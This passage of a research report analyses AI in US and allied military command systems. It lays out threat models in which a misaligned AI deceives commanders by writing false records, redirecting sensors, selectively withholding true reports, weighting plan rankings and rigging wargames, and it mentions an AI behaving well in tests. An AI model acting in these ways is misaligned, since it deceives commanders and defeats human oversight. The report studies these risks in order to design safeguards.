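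CSIS says the number of strikes on the first day was a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't explain how it made the comparison. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Stanley's testimony gives two different accounts of how much targeting times fell, "days into seconds" and "weeks to hours," perhaps because he meant different stages of the work.

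The evidence that Maven saves labour is better. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The saving may be smaller in a war, which is harder than an exercise, but even a much smaller saving would leave far fewer people who might notice something wrong with a list of targets.

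The AI may do a larger share of the reading than of any other work. Officials told Terrill that the military uses Maven to process about six million pages of text a day. Reading that much would take 12,500 people, each reading a page a minute for eight hours. People can't check most of what the software leaves out, as with the comparisons that Israel's Habsora makes without alerting an analyst.

### What Agent Network's agents may do

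Agent Network, launched in June 2026, is meant to do more of this reading without being asked. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents turn what they find in intelligence and operational systems into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Agent Network builds on software from Palantir and from Lumbra, a smaller company whose software coordinates AI agents.

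The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This rules out the most alarming uses but still leaves the agents much discretion. If an agent finds 30 possible responses to an enemy movement and presents three, it has rejected 27 without selecting or striking a target. An agent could also nominate a target for a person to approve, because the selection would then not be autonomous.

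The announcement does not specify whether the agents can change the records they scan or can send a drone to look at something. Those permissions would affect a misaligned AI's leverage at least as much as the ban on striking.

### Five kinds of access

An AI on a command network could have any of five permissions:

- **Read:** see reports, plans, messages and sensor data.
- **Recommend:** put options in front of people.
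- **Write:** add to or change records that other people rely on.
- **Task sensors:** decide where drones, satellites and radars look.
- **Order:** send instructions that units treat as valid.

Suppose a misaligned AI in the allied headquarters is trying to move a loyal brigade away from the capital. If it can only read, it can learn where the brigade is and what would worry the staff enough to move it, but it can't act on what it learns. If it can also recommend, it can propose sending the brigade to the river crossings and claim that enemy tanks are gathering there, but an officer would probably check the map and find no tanks.

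If the AI also had permission to write to the record, it could put the tanks on the map itself. An officer who followed the correct procedure and checked the AI's recommendation against the record would then find that the two agree.

| Permissions in addition to reading | What the AI could do | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Learn where the brigade is and who commands it | It has no way to act |
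| Recommend | Propose the move | An officer finds no evidence of the tanks |
| Recommend and write | Propose the move and enter a false report of tanks | A source that the AI can't edit |
| Recommend and task sensors | Propose the move and keep drones away from the empty riverbank | Somebody asks why nobody is watching the river |
| Order | Move the brigade directly | Other officers see it moving and ask why |
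| Order and write | Move the brigade and leave its symbol outside the capital | The brigade's own soldiers, who know where they are |

Suppose the officer consults three independent sources, each with a 70% chance of exposing the false report. The chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1 in 37. If the AI can rewrite two of the sources, only one real check remains, and the chance rises to 30%. If the AI can also point the last sensor somewhere else, nothing contradicts the report. The numbers are invented, and real sources are rarely independent, but the example shows why permission to rewrite sources and permission to redirect sensors, each modest, can be more dangerous together than either is alone.

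A rule that only people may give orders would block only the last two rows of the table. It would not stop an AI that can recommend the move and also write records or task sensors, because the AI could shape the evidence that leads a person to approve the move. Keeping some evidence that the AI can neither edit nor redirect therefore seems at least as important.

Maven's AI already has limited write access. Its vision models put labels on the shared display, though people are supposed to validate them. Terrill also reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. If an AI assistant drafted those reports and Marines approved them without much thought, the AI would in practice be writing the record that higher headquarters read.

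An assistant's power depends largely on whether it has its own permissions or borrows those of the person using it. It should not be able to order a strike in Maven just because the colonel using it can. If each assistant had a separate account, administrators could restrict it, and the logs would show which entries a machine had made. The Pentagon's preferred approach to network security, called zero trust, could help because it verifies every person or device that asks for access, but someone would still have to decide what each assistant is permitted to do.

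People's access has grown very quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a May 2024 contract was meant to bring Maven to thousands of users at five major commands. Within the Marine Corps, only certain units could use it until October 2026, and only on a secret network. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that authorised Marines in all the corps' main commands can now have accounts on every network they are cleared for. A source said these included unclassified, secret and top-secret versions. NATO has its own Maven, open to everyone in the command that runs its operations, and *Melting the frozen middle* (Forces News) reports that all 32 members have access. Stanley has asked how the Pentagon could extend its AI-based approach to more than three million users.

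Giving many people access can be a protection, since a sergeant standing on the riverbank could see tanks marked there on the map and report that there are none. However, it also means that a false entry reaches more people at once, and that more of them have an assistant acting for them. An AI that served users on several networks might combine facts that few officers see together, although keeping the networks separate should limit this.

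### The dispute over Anthropic's Claude

Military administrators can set an AI's permissions without knowing how it will use them. The company that trained the model knows more about its behaviour but may have no control over its use. In 2026, control became a source of conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude had powered Maven's language features.

Anthropic's terms allowed most military uses of Claude but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything lawful. In the negotiations, which are recounted in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law hadn't anticipated AI's surveillance capabilities. Defense Secretary Hegseth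 accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a legal category meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.

A Pentagon memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. In August the California court rejected this reasoning and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The two prohibitions were "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

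On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. The court found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national-security risk, according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Gregory Katsas, one of the majority judges, had suggested at a hearing in May that the case did not depend on a remote off switch. "The model is unpredictable," he said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

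The judges were considering sabotage by a company, but the facts also matter for misalignment. Cutting a model off from its maker prevents the maker from changing it during a war, but it doesn't remove aims the model acquired in training, and the maker can't see any misbehaviour that follows. The version of Claude for national-security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring system cannot intervene, so the military has to do the monitoring. The military also tests each new model before use, although a scheming AI would have a reason to behave well in those tests. Katsas's worry applies to every supplier, since the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

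The dispute also showed how hard it can be to withdraw a model. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't easily enable other models in classified systems. CSIS cites press reports that US forces used Claude through Maven in the Iran war. If so, they kept relying on a model that their leaders had called an unacceptable threat. A military that discovered signs of misalignment during a war might also have to choose between using a model it had better reasons to distrust and going without one, because no replacement was ready.

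A model removed from the network might still influence it through software the model writes. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers in the California case said that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for national-security systems, but that the department could forbid this by other means.

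### One network or many?

The Pentagon is using Maven for more of its work. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent, separately budgeted programme. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform, the Joint Fires Network, for fiscal 2027.

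But the network is far from unified. In April 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide investment in CJADC2 or measure its progress, and that the services were working on their own projects largely in isolation. Overly strict classification kept the services from sharing data, and the officials leading CJADC2 told GAO that solving this was outside their role.

That audit predates most of Maven's growth, but rival systems still exist. The Army is developing its own, called Next Generation Command and Control, which GAO (2026) reviewed in August. DefenseScoop reports that the Army is seeking nearly $4 billion to develop it further, significantly more than it requested the previous year.

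Auditors see this fragmentation as waste, but it also limits what one misaligned AI could reach, as the variety of tools does in Ukraine. An officer could check a false report in Maven against the Army's system. This protection would weaken if agents could read and write in both. Agent Network's agents are meant to scan many systems, so they could gain access to all of those systems even if the Pentagon never merged them.

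The Pentagon is also using more suppliers, which makes it easier to drop any one of them. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide AI for classified networks, although CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would become available in Maven. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI portal, on 31 August.

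Whether it also makes misuse less likely depends on how the models work together. Suppose three models each have, independently, a 1% chance of being misaligned. If each handles a different task and any one could cause serious harm alone, the chance that at least one is misaligned is almost 3%, so using three suppliers is worse than using one. If a harmful action needs all three to agree, the chance that all three are misaligned is one in a million. Models trained on similar data would probably share some faults, so their risks wouldn't be fully independent. But the gap between the two arrangements is large enough that the Pentagon should care more about whether one model can veto another than about how many it buys.

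## How AI shapes the picture that commanders see

An AI that put false tanks on a map would risk being caught, because a sergeant on the riverbank could report that there were none. If the same AI maintained the common operational picture, it might get the brigade to leave the capital without entering anything false or arguing with anybody. It could do this by choosing which true reports the commander saw and how prominently they appeared.

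Building such a picture takes about seven steps. The table shows how an AI could slant each step, using only accurate statements, to make the commander expect an attack in the north.

| Step | What the software does | A slant that needs no false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Chooses which sensors and reports to read | Reads reports of northern movements at once and leaves reports of withdrawals in a queue |
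| Detecting | Marks objects in images and video | Marks every "possible tank" in the north, but only near-certain ones elsewhere |
| Merging | Decides which reports describe the same thing | Lists one northern column twice, because two drones filmed it |
| Scoring confidence | Attaches a probability to each item | Shows "95% tank" in bold, although this is no evidence that the tank will attack |
| Ranking | Puts the items in order | Lists a northern troop movement first and a northern withdrawal fortieth |
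| Summarising | Condenses many items into a few lines | Writes that northern tank sightings have doubled, but not that they rose from two to four |
| Choosing where to look next | Sends drones and satellites to fill gaps | Watches the north more closely, so that sightings there increase |

The slants can reinforce each other. If drones spend twice as long over the north, they will probably see more tanks there even if none have moved, and the summary can then report the increase.

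Maven already does much of the detecting. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* describes the US Army's V Corps using it on thousands of hours of surveillance video. Croxton reports the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now receive them within minutes, with the detections already marked. When commanders first see an image, the software has therefore already selected what to highlight in it.

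Staff officers have always made these choices too, and they have their own biases and ambitions. But a large staff divides the seven steps among many people, who may notice each other's omissions, whereas one AI could perform them all. Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that militaries can gain power by structuring an adversary's choices, for example by filtering information. An AI inside a headquarters could structure its own commander's choices in the same way.

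### How true reports can produce a wrong estimate

Suppose the commander thinks there is a 30% chance of an attack in the north and would move the brigade if that chance rose above 50%. Four reports arrive. Two are that ammunition trucks are heading north and that engineers are clearing a minefield there, and each is four times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. The other two are that troops in the north have gone on leave and that a bridging unit has left the area, and each is four times as likely if no attack is coming.

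A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. Each confirming report multiplies the odds by four and each contrary report divides them by four, so two of each leave the odds at 3 to 7. With only the two confirming reports, the odds become 3 × 4 × 4 to 7, or 48 to 7, which is a chance of about 87%.

| Reports the commander sees | Odds of an attack | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| Two confirming, one contrary | 12 to 7 | 63% |
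| Two confirming | 48 to 7 | 87% |
| Two contrary | 3 to 112 | 3% |

The second row may be the most useful to a misaligned AI, because the commander sees evidence on both sides, which looks fair, and still moves the brigade.

The rise to 87% depends on the commander not knowing about the selection. A commander who knew that four reports had arrived, and that the AI showed only confirming ones, could work out that the other two were contrary and return to 30%. Displaying the number of withheld reports on each subject would therefore be a simple protection, as long as something other than the AI counted them.

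More sources also make it easier for an AI to mislead commanders by choosing which true reports to show them. Suppose each source independently sends a confirming report 80% of the time if an attack is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't, so each confirming report again multiplies the odds of an attack by four. If no attack is coming, the chance that at least two of four sources send a confirming report is 18%. With 20 sources, it is 93%. More sources would improve an honest AI's estimate, but they would also give a misaligned AI more true reports to choose from.

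Real commanders don't calculate like this, and real reports are seldom independent. An experienced officer might also become suspicious if nothing contradicted a warning.

### European Command's Decision Advantage Environment

US European Command, which runs American military operations in Europe, is replacing its older methods of tracking events with a system called the Decision Advantage Environment. Three of its officers, Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025), write in *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* that the command previously relied on printed reports, PowerPoint briefings, emails and phone calls, and that staff compared information from several systems by hand. The new environment runs mainly on Maven and had more than 150 live data sources by April 2025. One of the command's rules for the project was that everyone should be able to understand what is happening "without a briefing".

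The environment also tracks when a decision is due. Military staffs use a decision support matrix, a list of "if, and, then" conditions that links the enemy's actions to a decision the commander must make. For example, if engineers clear the minefield and bridging units move north, then the commander must decide whether to commit the reserve. Officers used to update the matrix by hand in PowerPoint, but live data now feeds it. Quinn and colleagues want AI agents to monitor these conditions and alert the officers on watch. An agent that raised one alert promptly and another an hour late would influence which decision the commander considered first.

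The plans have since grown. General Alexus Grynkewich (2026), who leads the command, told the Senate in March that it uses AI to analyse open-source information faster. In May Stanley told Congress that the environment turns Maven into an AI-powered capability that will "replace the legacy Common Operations Picture", and that the next step is a project using AI agents. He also said that Maven gives everyone from front-line operators to the president a "single-pane-of-glass". An omission from that shared view, like a false entry, could therefore affect all of them.

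With the live system, commanders do not rely on slides that can be out of date before anybody presents them, and the staff may save hundreds of hours of work a week. But the old methods provided some protection, because a general could ask the briefing officer what they had left out, and officers who compared several systems by hand could find contradictions. Quinn and colleagues do not measure whether commanders now understand events more accurately.

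### An agent that helps grade its own work

In the warship scenario from Richard and colleagues, the AI agent that chooses which sensors to query also decides where the picture has gaps, so the picture's completeness depends partly on the system that assesses it. The agent could truthfully report that it had filled nine of the ten gaps it had identified, even if it had failed to identify an eleventh.

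In the scenario, the same agent passes the picture from one watch to the next without marking which parts are observations and which are its own inferences. A guess that a submarine had probably turned north could become evidence for the next guess. The relieving officer would have no way to tell how much of the picture came from observation.

Such an agent is hard to test because it may consult different sources each time. If its picture improves, testers can't easily tell whether the test conditions or the different sources caused the improvement. Richard and colleagues reason from how these systems work and have not tested one.

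### Experiments with cadets, soldiers and consumers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the detecting and scoring steps. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A high-confidence label meant that the adviser had been tested extensively, and a low-confidence label meant that testing was still in progress.

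| Condition | Cadets who changed their answer | Public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence label | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Low-confidence label | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Only the cadets' response to the confidence label was statistically significant. In the paper's descriptive statistics, overall switching is about twice these rates, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the ratio between the two labels is more informative than the percentages.

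Kahn and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of good judgement, since a well-tested system usually deserves more trust. However, they made the advice in this experiment right or wrong at random, so the label did not indicate whether it was correct. The cadets still changed their answers almost twice as often when the label was favourable. Training officers to heed confidence labels may therefore give more influence to whoever sets the labels, which might be the AI itself.

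Other soldiers have been warier of AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real targeting interface in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that participants strongly distrusted the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) adds that they approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers, but that more detail eliminated the difference. The team found no automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Simulations described by the Australian Army Research Centre also suggest that people sometimes disregard a decision-support system's output.

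This distrust would protect a commander only if the display showed which items came from an AI, and a merged picture might not show this. The detail that overcame the soldiers' distrust could also be selective, since an AI could support a misleading conclusion by reporting some accurate facts and omitting others.

Most research on AI summaries has studied consumers. In *First Impressions* (2026), people saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most said they valued the reviews more, but the summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as they ranked it above the reviews. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading one by a human. Choosing a product is very different from moving a brigade, but the *First Impressions* result is a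 reason to doubt officers who say they ignore the summary. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal, warns that intelligence analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, though it argues this without measuring it.

None of these studies establishes how much an AI could change officers' judgements by reordering or withholding true reports. An experiment could test this by giving one group of officers all four reports about the north and withholding the contrary ones from a second group.

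### A true answer about the wrong aircraft

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner, Flight 655, for an attacking fighter and shot it down. All 290 people aboard the airliner died.

One of the errors arose when the Vincennes's Aegis combat system merged its track of the airliner with that of a second American warship, the USS Sides. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the system's computer gave the airliner the Sides's track number, 4131, and then reassigned the airliner's earlier number, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474, the crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the Navy jet, but the airliner was climbing, and approaching at 360 knots.

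The display layout may also have contributed. *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that the large screens Rogers was probably watching did not show speed or altitude, so he depended on radar operators to tell him both. The defense secretary said the Navy would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

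Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of too little trust in machines. In their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the radar could have measured the airliner correctly while Rogers received the figures for another aircraft. Nobody was trying to deceive Rogers and the system used no modern AI, so the case is evidence only that accurate data can mislead a commander after software changes what a label refers to.

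The captain of the Sides correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian, based on his own radar and the lack of a fighter's electronic emissions. But he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture and did not tell Rogers.

### What could reveal a slanted picture

A rival source of intelligence is useful only if the people who have it speak up. They may hesitate, as the captain of the Sides did, if a more advanced system gives a different picture. They also need their own data. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that meaningful human oversight is plausible if people keep independent inputs, but may be an illusion if they rely on the machine's inputs.

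Commanders in Europe could have more than one AI-generated picture of the battlefield. NATO (2026) announced that its version of Maven had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June. Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* that the French Army planned to test its own command system in a NATO exercise the same month. The French Army has also developed its own language model for staff officers. As with Ukraine's separate targeting tools, a second system could reveal a slant in the first one's ranking, but not a report missing from feeds that both systems share.

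Troops on the spot are much better at disproving false reports than at noticing selective ones. A sergeant in the north would confirm that the ammunition trucks were real. Another soldier might know that the bridging unit had left, but would have no reason to mention it unless they knew the commander hadn't heard.

Access to raw reports helps if people know what to look for. Suppose the AI leaves 10,000 reports out of the day's picture, including the two contrary ones. An officer who reads 100 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding either. A search for every omitted report about the north should find both, but only if the search doesn't depend on the same AI.

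Later events can correct the record, sometimes quickly. In the first official account of the Vincennes incident, the airliner was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty submitted the Navy's findings, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), less than four weeks after the attack. They placed the airliner inside the corridor, climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

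A single failed forecast proves little. If an AI correctly put the chance of a northern attack at 87%, there would still be no attack about one time in eight. Three such warnings in a row would all be wrong only about once in 500 times, so a headquarters that recorded the results could detect an AI that habitually slanted the picture. An AI that slanted it only in the one crisis that mattered would leave no such pattern. If the commander moved the brigade north and no attack followed, the staff might conclude that the brigade had deterred it.

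## AI-written plans and human approval

Militaries are testing software that drafts battle plans for commanders. A misaligned AI in this role could leave the reports on the commander's map accurate and still influence the decision. For example, it could get the loyal brigade out of the capital by offering the allied commander three workable plans for retaking the province, all of which send the brigade to the river.

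### How software produces a course of action

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) divide military planning into four steps and propose AI tools for them. The staff analyse the mission, develop courses of action and test them in wargames, and the fourth step is the decision.

In an automated version, a language model reads the orders from higher command and picks out the objective, the constraints and the available forces. Other software combines images, maps and reports to predict what the enemy will do. Park and colleagues warn that plans depend heavily on this prediction, so a mistake in it can spoil everything that follows.

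The software then generates options by combining units, routes and timings. One bomber with three possible routes, four mixes of supporting aircraft and five departure times has 60 possible plans. A simulation plays each plan against the predicted enemy moves and estimates, for example, how long the plan would take and how many soldiers would die. The software ranks the plans and shows the commander a few.

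To rank plans, somebody must decide how much each consideration counts. In the invented example below, the software gives five plans marks out of ten and shows the commander the three with the highest totals, in bold.

| Plan | Speed | Low losses | Safety of the capital | Total, equal weights | Total, speed counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the bridges; the brigade stays | 4 | 9 | 9 | **22** | 30 |
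| Seize one crossing with other troops; the brigade stays | 5 | 5 | 9 | **19** | 29 |
| Seize one crossing with the brigade | 8 | 7 | 3 | **18** | **34** |
| Bomb the bridges, then send the brigade across | 7 | 7 | 3 | 17 | **31** |
| Seize both crossings with the brigade | 9 | 4 | 2 | 15 | **33** |

If all the criteria have equal weight, the commander can keep the brigade at home by choosing either of the top two plans. If speed has triple weight, the brigade will leave home no matter which plan the commander picks. All three plans may be sound, and a good officer could defend the emphasis on speed.

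An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI can narrow a decision before the commander knows there is a choice to make. It calls this "decision space construction" and blames it mainly on institutions that value speed over deliberation. This is different from automation bias, because the commander never sees the plans that would have kept the brigade at home.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

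Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies build the tools quickly, in two weeks for the second experiment, and the Air Force compares the tools' results with those of military staff. A larger version in May 2026, called MASH, linked three tools, which identified objects, matched weapons to them and generated courses of action.

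| Experiment | People without the tools | With AI tools | Plans judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 (2025) | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | AI "on par" with people |
| DASH 3 (September 2025) | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% for the best AI tool, 48% for people |
| MASH (May 2026) | One task in 50–60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | No figure given |

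The DASH 2 speeds come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The accuracy rating comes from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The other rows draw on Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle*.

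The DASH 2 speeds don't include the time needed to judge a plan. If an officer needed five minutes to read each one, the three human plans would take 31 minutes to write and read, and the ten machine plans just over 50. The AI saves time only if officers read fewer of the plans or read them faster. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In a real headquarters, software would have to discard nearly all of them before anyone looked at the rest.

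The errors in DASH 2 were also hard to spot. A Space Force general on the project said that some AI plans overlooked relevant factors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, one example was a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. The 97% figure from DASH 3 is weak evidence that developers have fixed this, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Instead, the organisers had people announce its effects, such as a closed airfield.

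The comparison with people in DASH 3 is also lopsided because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read them. Generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning, and the project's leader said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force ran another DASH in July 2026, but its account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or workable plans.

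Today's tools may well do better. But the evaluators asked whether a plan was viable and tactically valid, and all three plans that send the brigade to the river could meet both criteria.

### Thunderforge

The DASH tools handle problems such as planning one airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a contract for Thunderforge, which is much closer to command. Scale AI leads the work, with Anduril and Microsoft, for the US commands in the Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) reports that the commands are to use it for "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment".

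DefenseScoop (2025) reports that Thunderforge is meant to draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages and risks. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that Pacific Command later planned to use it in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. No one seems to have published a measurement of how good Thunderforge's plans are.

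Having the same AI write the plans and run the wargames could weaken an important check. The AI could make every plan that kept the brigade at home lose in simulation. A commander who asked for evidence would then get a wargame that supported the AI's choice. A simulation that the AI didn't control would be a much better test.

### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published a model that separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In the model, a boss has the right to choose among several projects, some of them disastrous, and a subordinate proposes one. The boss chooses if they know what each project is worth, but otherwise accepts the proposal if the subordinate's interests are close enough to their own, because choosing blindly would be more dangerous.

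Suppose a general can properly evaluate one in five of an AI's proposals, and the AI can always identify the plan it prefers. The AI then effectively makes four-fifths of the decisions, although the general signs all of them. If the AI's preferred plan is also the best one for the general 95% of the time, the general gets the best plan in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 96%, of cases. If the two match only half the time, the figure falls to 60%. The general signs every plan in both cases, so counting approvals can't distinguish the two AIs.

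A general who can't evaluate any of the alternatives has only formal authority. The general can still refuse to sign, which matters, but can't tell when to refuse.

Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate gains real authority when the boss is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when the subordinate has a good reputation. AI planning tools could create all three conditions at once. The 300 solutions per problem in DASH 2 would overload anyone who had to review them, and targeting shows how urgency can give a subordinate real authority.

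### Eighty-six seconds per target

US forces reportedly struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours on the first day of the Iran campaign. At that rate, one person reviewing every target without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten reviewers dividing the targets among them would have about 14 minutes per target. If each target needed two hours of checking, the force would need about 83 reviewers working at any moment, or about 250 people in eight-hour shifts.

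This arithmetic can make a review look hastier than it was. Staff may have examined a bridge for weeks before the war and needed only to confirm on the day that nothing had changed. In a scenario in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, but intelligence staff have already studied the target for 16 hours. The commander has never met those staff, and their work came from an allied country. A commander may be able to check a well-supported conclusion in 90 seconds, but would need far longer to reach one independently.

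If ten reviewers split the 1,000 targets, each sees only 100 and would probably not notice if the list as a whole spared one enemy division. Whoever is responsible for the whole list still has 86 seconds per target.

Approving attacks individually also does little to limit their total number. Shereshevsky imagines people finding 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI finding 50 a day, about 180 times as many. With the same staff, a target that used to get an eight-hour review would get less than three minutes. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany worry that armies have often held back from lawful attacks partly because they couldn't find or strike every target. A reviewer who asks only whether each attack is lawful could approve them all, and the force might fight a far more destructive campaign than anyone had decided on. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and accepts that armies without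 the software might still attack everything they could.

### What the experiments measured

The West Point aircraft identification experiment described earlier repeated one that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran on 9,000 adults in nine countries and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Their participants first practised five times with feedback. The researchers then made the advice right or wrong at random, as at West Point.

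Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. If the advice was right half the time, it should have contradicted them in about half the rounds. Assuming that hardly anybody changed an answer the adviser agreed with, they switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of the disagreements. By the same reasoning, the West Point cadets switched in a little over a quarter of theirs. Participants couldn't have known that the advice was random, so deferring to it wasn't necessarily foolish.

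Knowledge affected how readily people deferred. Among those advised by an AI, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those moderately familiar, and 22% for the most familiar. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18% of the time when an AI advised them, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which people who can judge for themselves keep more real authority.

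Kahn and colleagues thought the pressure of fast-moving combat might make officers rely on machines too much. The cadets' lower rate is some evidence against this, but it may not hold for a tired staff in a war, because the cadets were volunteers working for a little extra credit and made up fewer than half of the students on one course. The paper also cites a review of earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Reviewers might therefore be least vigilant with a scheming AI that had no errors on its record.

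The Israeli soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* distrusted the algorithm, as the previous section described. A reader's summary on Schneier on Security adds that soldiers who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Approval depended on the soldiers' attitudes as well as the algorithm's advice, and an AI with information about its reviewers could try to exploit this.

In all of these experiments, people could accept or reject what they were shown, but no experiment tested whether they would notice that the best option was missing. The results therefore give some reassurance about officers who check a single target, but almost none about a commander choosing among three plans shortlisted from 300.

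### Lavender

The best-known claims that human approval was a formality date from April 2024. Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's army had relied heavily in Gaza on Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants. He wrote that Lavender marked some 37,000 people and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds approving a target. At that speed, one person could get through the whole list in 26 eight-hour shifts.

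The army denied this and called the reported figures baseless. It acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said its systems helped human analysts without replacing them.

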